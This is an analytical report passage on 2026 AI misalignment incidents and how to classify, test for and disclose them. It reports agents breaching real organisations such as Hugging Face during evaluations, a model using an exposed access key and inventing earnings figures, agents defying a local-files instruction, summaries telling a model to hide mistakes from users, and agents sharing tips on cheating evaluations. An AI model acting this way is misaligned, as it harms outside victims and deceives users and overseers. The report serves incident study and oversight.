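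That is good news for customers, but it also means OpenAI had tested its models in a much more dangerous configuration than the one it sells. A propensity test of the finished product would probably have looked reassuring and missed the danger inside the company. Testers should therefore run propensity tests in every configuration the developer uses, including the one for capability tests.

### Breaches at three organisations, and ten runs in Britain

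Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI among the companies that reported such incidents months after they happened.

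A misconfigured evaluation is a human error, but the model's behavior needs its own classification. Suppose testers tell a model that every system it can reach is part of the exercise, but a wrong setting lets it reach a real company, which it attacks. The attack is a mistake if nothing the model sees reveals that the company is real, and misalignment if the model finds real customers' records and continues anyway. Three breaches by different models could easily fall into different categories, so an investigator should classify each one separately.

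The score on a capability test can't reveal this kind of failure, because breaking into the real company may count as success. The tester needs a separate record of which systems the agent reached. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, partly because of incidents of this kind.

In AISI's July incident, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. AISI had asked for attacks within a permitted scope. If an agent's instructions stated that scope, the agent had the information to recognise that it was overstepping. If the scope was only in the testers' plans, the agent made a mistake and the testers should have written clearer instructions.

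AISI stopped its related evaluations, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had let an evaluation continue after tracing suspicious activity to it. Stopping is the better default because a false alarm delays testing by a few days, while a real attack may have victims who don't yet know about it.

The share of agents that overstep is a poor predictor of how much damage they will do. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of the total. They did so much damage because they shared what they found and divided up the work.

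### A question about earnings

The fourth case began with a routine question. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that an OpenAI model couldn't retrieve earnings figures it was looking for in a California county, so it found an access key that someone had left exposed online and used it without authorisation. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* adds that the key gave access only to metadata, and that the model also tried to sign up for access with temporary email addresses. The incident took place on 15 May, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later.

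The model then made up the figures and, according to OpenAI, "presented them as data from the requested source" (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). This isn't misuse, because the person who asked wanted accurate figures and nobody intended the unauthorised access or the invention.

The model used somebody else's key without permission and invented figures, and both actions count as misalignment. Invented figures are often a mistake, because a model may have no sign that a number is wrong. Here, the model had just failed to get the data, so it had enough information to recognise that the figures were false. A developer that recorded only the wrong answer would probably send the case to its product-quality team and miss the unauthorised use of the key.

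A test like the one for the borrowed password would catch the unauthorised access. To test for invented data, a tester could make the requested source unavailable and check whether the agent reports that it is unavailable. OpenAI's response covers part of this by expanding the automatic graders it uses in training, so that they reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The same training would help with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym.

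OpenAI published this case on 16 September with five others. In one of the others, agents were filling in a shared workbook under instructions to use only local files. A faulty configuration kept them from reaching each other's files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public website. The agents broke a clear instruction, which is misalignment, but a human error led them to do it. OpenAI repaired the configuration and turned off live internet access during training. Repairing the configuration alone would have left the agents just as likely to break the rule the next time something failed.

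In another case, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions in their working summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this type of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. This roughly eightfold drop is progress if the monitoring was equally sensitive for both models. OpenAI warns that its six reports describe individual cases and don't show how often its models are misaligned overall.

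### What each label implied about responsibility

The Hugging Face attack had several labels within six weeks, each suggesting that a different party was responsible. Hugging Face first treated it as an outside attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were involved. This was reasonable, because an intrusion by a misaligned model can look the same in the victim's logs as one by a criminal's model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, three days before it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

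After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A lack of malicious intent would rule out misuse by the company, but not carelessness, which can make a person liable for harm they never intended.

In late July, Fortune (2026) published an article with a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". If so, the attack was a mistake, and whoever designed the test would be mostly responsible. METR's later evidence contradicts the heading, at least for the agents whose reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. The Fortune article also described an agent that behaved somewhat cautiously and wasn't trying to break things. This is compatible with misalignment, because an agent can know that an action is forbidden without wanting to cause damage.

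OpenAI called the behaviour "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which presents the attack partly as an unsolved research problem shared by the whole industry. OpenAI also admitted failures of its own. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a post the same day that they "should have". Only the second wording accepts that OpenAI was at fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the company's conduct, reporting that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

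METR said little about the company's responsibility because its assignment was to investigate what the agents did and why. Its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The lack of comment on management therefore doesn't mean METR found that management did well. METR also depended on OpenAI for access. It acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions.

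Others called such events accidents. The programmer Simon Willison files his posts on the attack under "accidental-cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026), and Financial Express reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used the word "accidents" for AI incidents. The term is consistent with OpenAI's label, because misalignment is a type of accidental harm. But it is less precise, since it could also describe an agent that had no way of knowing it had left the exercise.

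Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts thought companies could have prevented many of these incidents with basic cyber controls. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio emphasised the models instead, telling Fortune (2026) that recent ones cheat, lie and scheme more than earlier ones. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

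Chen's answer fits the evidence best. Better isolation might well have protected Hugging Face, but it is a less complete solution for the model that looked up earnings figures, because an agent often needs internet access to find such figures. Although OpenAI can disconnect a model in training, it can't do the same for every agent its customers use.

A label can also affect what a company discloses. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating on evaluations. OpenAI said this was misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. The label was accurate, but similarity to an earlier case is a poor reason not to report a new one. The wiki's owners were separate victims, and a repeated failure suggests that the earlier remedy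 wasn't enough.

An incident report should record cause and responsibility separately. The label "misalignment" describes how an agent behaved, but it doesn't establish whether the developer ignored an alert or a supplier sold faulty software.

### Tests as a source of harm

Frontier AI risk frameworks treat tests mainly as a way to measure danger, but at OpenAI and Anthropic the tests themselves caused harm. A cyber capability test can be riskier than public release in some respects, because testers use the newest models, remove the filters, ask them for attacks and give them plenty of time. The people most at risk may have no connection with the developer and not know that a test is taking place.

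A developer should therefore assess the test environment before it runs the test, much as it would assess a product before release. The assessment should cover:

- which outside systems an agent could reach if one barrier failed
- whether every task has a permitted solution, or at least a permitted way to give up
- whether agents that are supposed to work separately could communicate
- who watches the test while it runs, and who has the authority to stop it
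- how the developer would find and warn anyone harmed

A filter that blocks attacks makes the test less accurate, because the model's score then partly measures the filter. A monitor that watches from outside affects accuracy much less, because the model can still attempt everything within the exercise. Stopping an agent that attacks a real company cuts its run short, but by then the run was no longer measuring what the testers wanted to know.

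OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also plans to test the alignment of models it will never release. According to the technical report, such behaviour doesn't "always fit neatly" into existing categories of safety and security incidents, so OpenAI is deciding which teams must respond and who can order a shutdown.

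By December 2026 OpenAI had gone furthest in putting these changes into published documents, but mostly outside its main framework. A statement quoted by thezvi says the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases and its later stage-by-stage reviews cover models in training, but its rewrite of the framework was not yet in force. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which dates from before these incidents came to light, requires only adequate security during further development.

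### How OpenAI now reports misalignment

OpenAI also adopted a policy for disclosing model misalignment, including in training and testing. The policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, accompanied the six reports of 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If colleagues decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders.

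The larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. In *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI told Varghese that the Hugging Face attack would have been handled as one of these investigations. The deadlines are therefore tightest for the least serious cases. Complex investigations take longer, and publishing details of a security flaw too early could help attackers. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. A firm deadline for that notice would make the promise much stronger, especially when people outside the company may need to protect themselves.

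The scope of the policy depends on how OpenAI defines misalignment, which Gulf News describes as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. That could include a mistake such as the misread order for "the old orders table", because the agent did something other than what was intended. Google DeepMind would count it as misalignment only if the agent had the information to recognise the error. Two companies could therefore publish very different numbers of misalignment incidents even if their models behaved identically.

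Automatic monitoring can't settle an incident's category either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag shows only that somebody should review the agent's actions, not that the user broke a rule or the agent disobeyed.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of incidents like the Hugging Face attack. They would ask which safeguards were active, whether separate instances of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

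A reviewer can use the table below for that first investigation, answering every question even after finding a likely cause.

| Question | Evidence to examine | What the answer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did any person set out to cause this harm? | Requests, account records, instructions planted in files | Whether there was misuse, and which safeguards to test |
| What had people asked and permitted the agent to do? | Instructions, stated scope, approvals and who gave them | Whether the agent overstepped |
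| Did the agent have the information to recognise that its action was unintended? | Files and messages it had read, its written reasoning, what other agents did in the same situation | Misalignment if yes, mistake if no |
| What did people get wrong? | Settings, impossible tasks, missing monitors, alerts that nobody acted on | Human remedies and responsibility |
| Who was harmed, inside or outside the company? | Every system the agent reached, not only the intended target | Whom to warn, and how soon |
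| Which test should have caught this? | The test's purpose, and whether it used the same configuration | Whether to add a test or change an existing one |
| Would the remedy also stop a different incident with the same cause? | A repeat of the task with a different obstacle | Whether to close the case |
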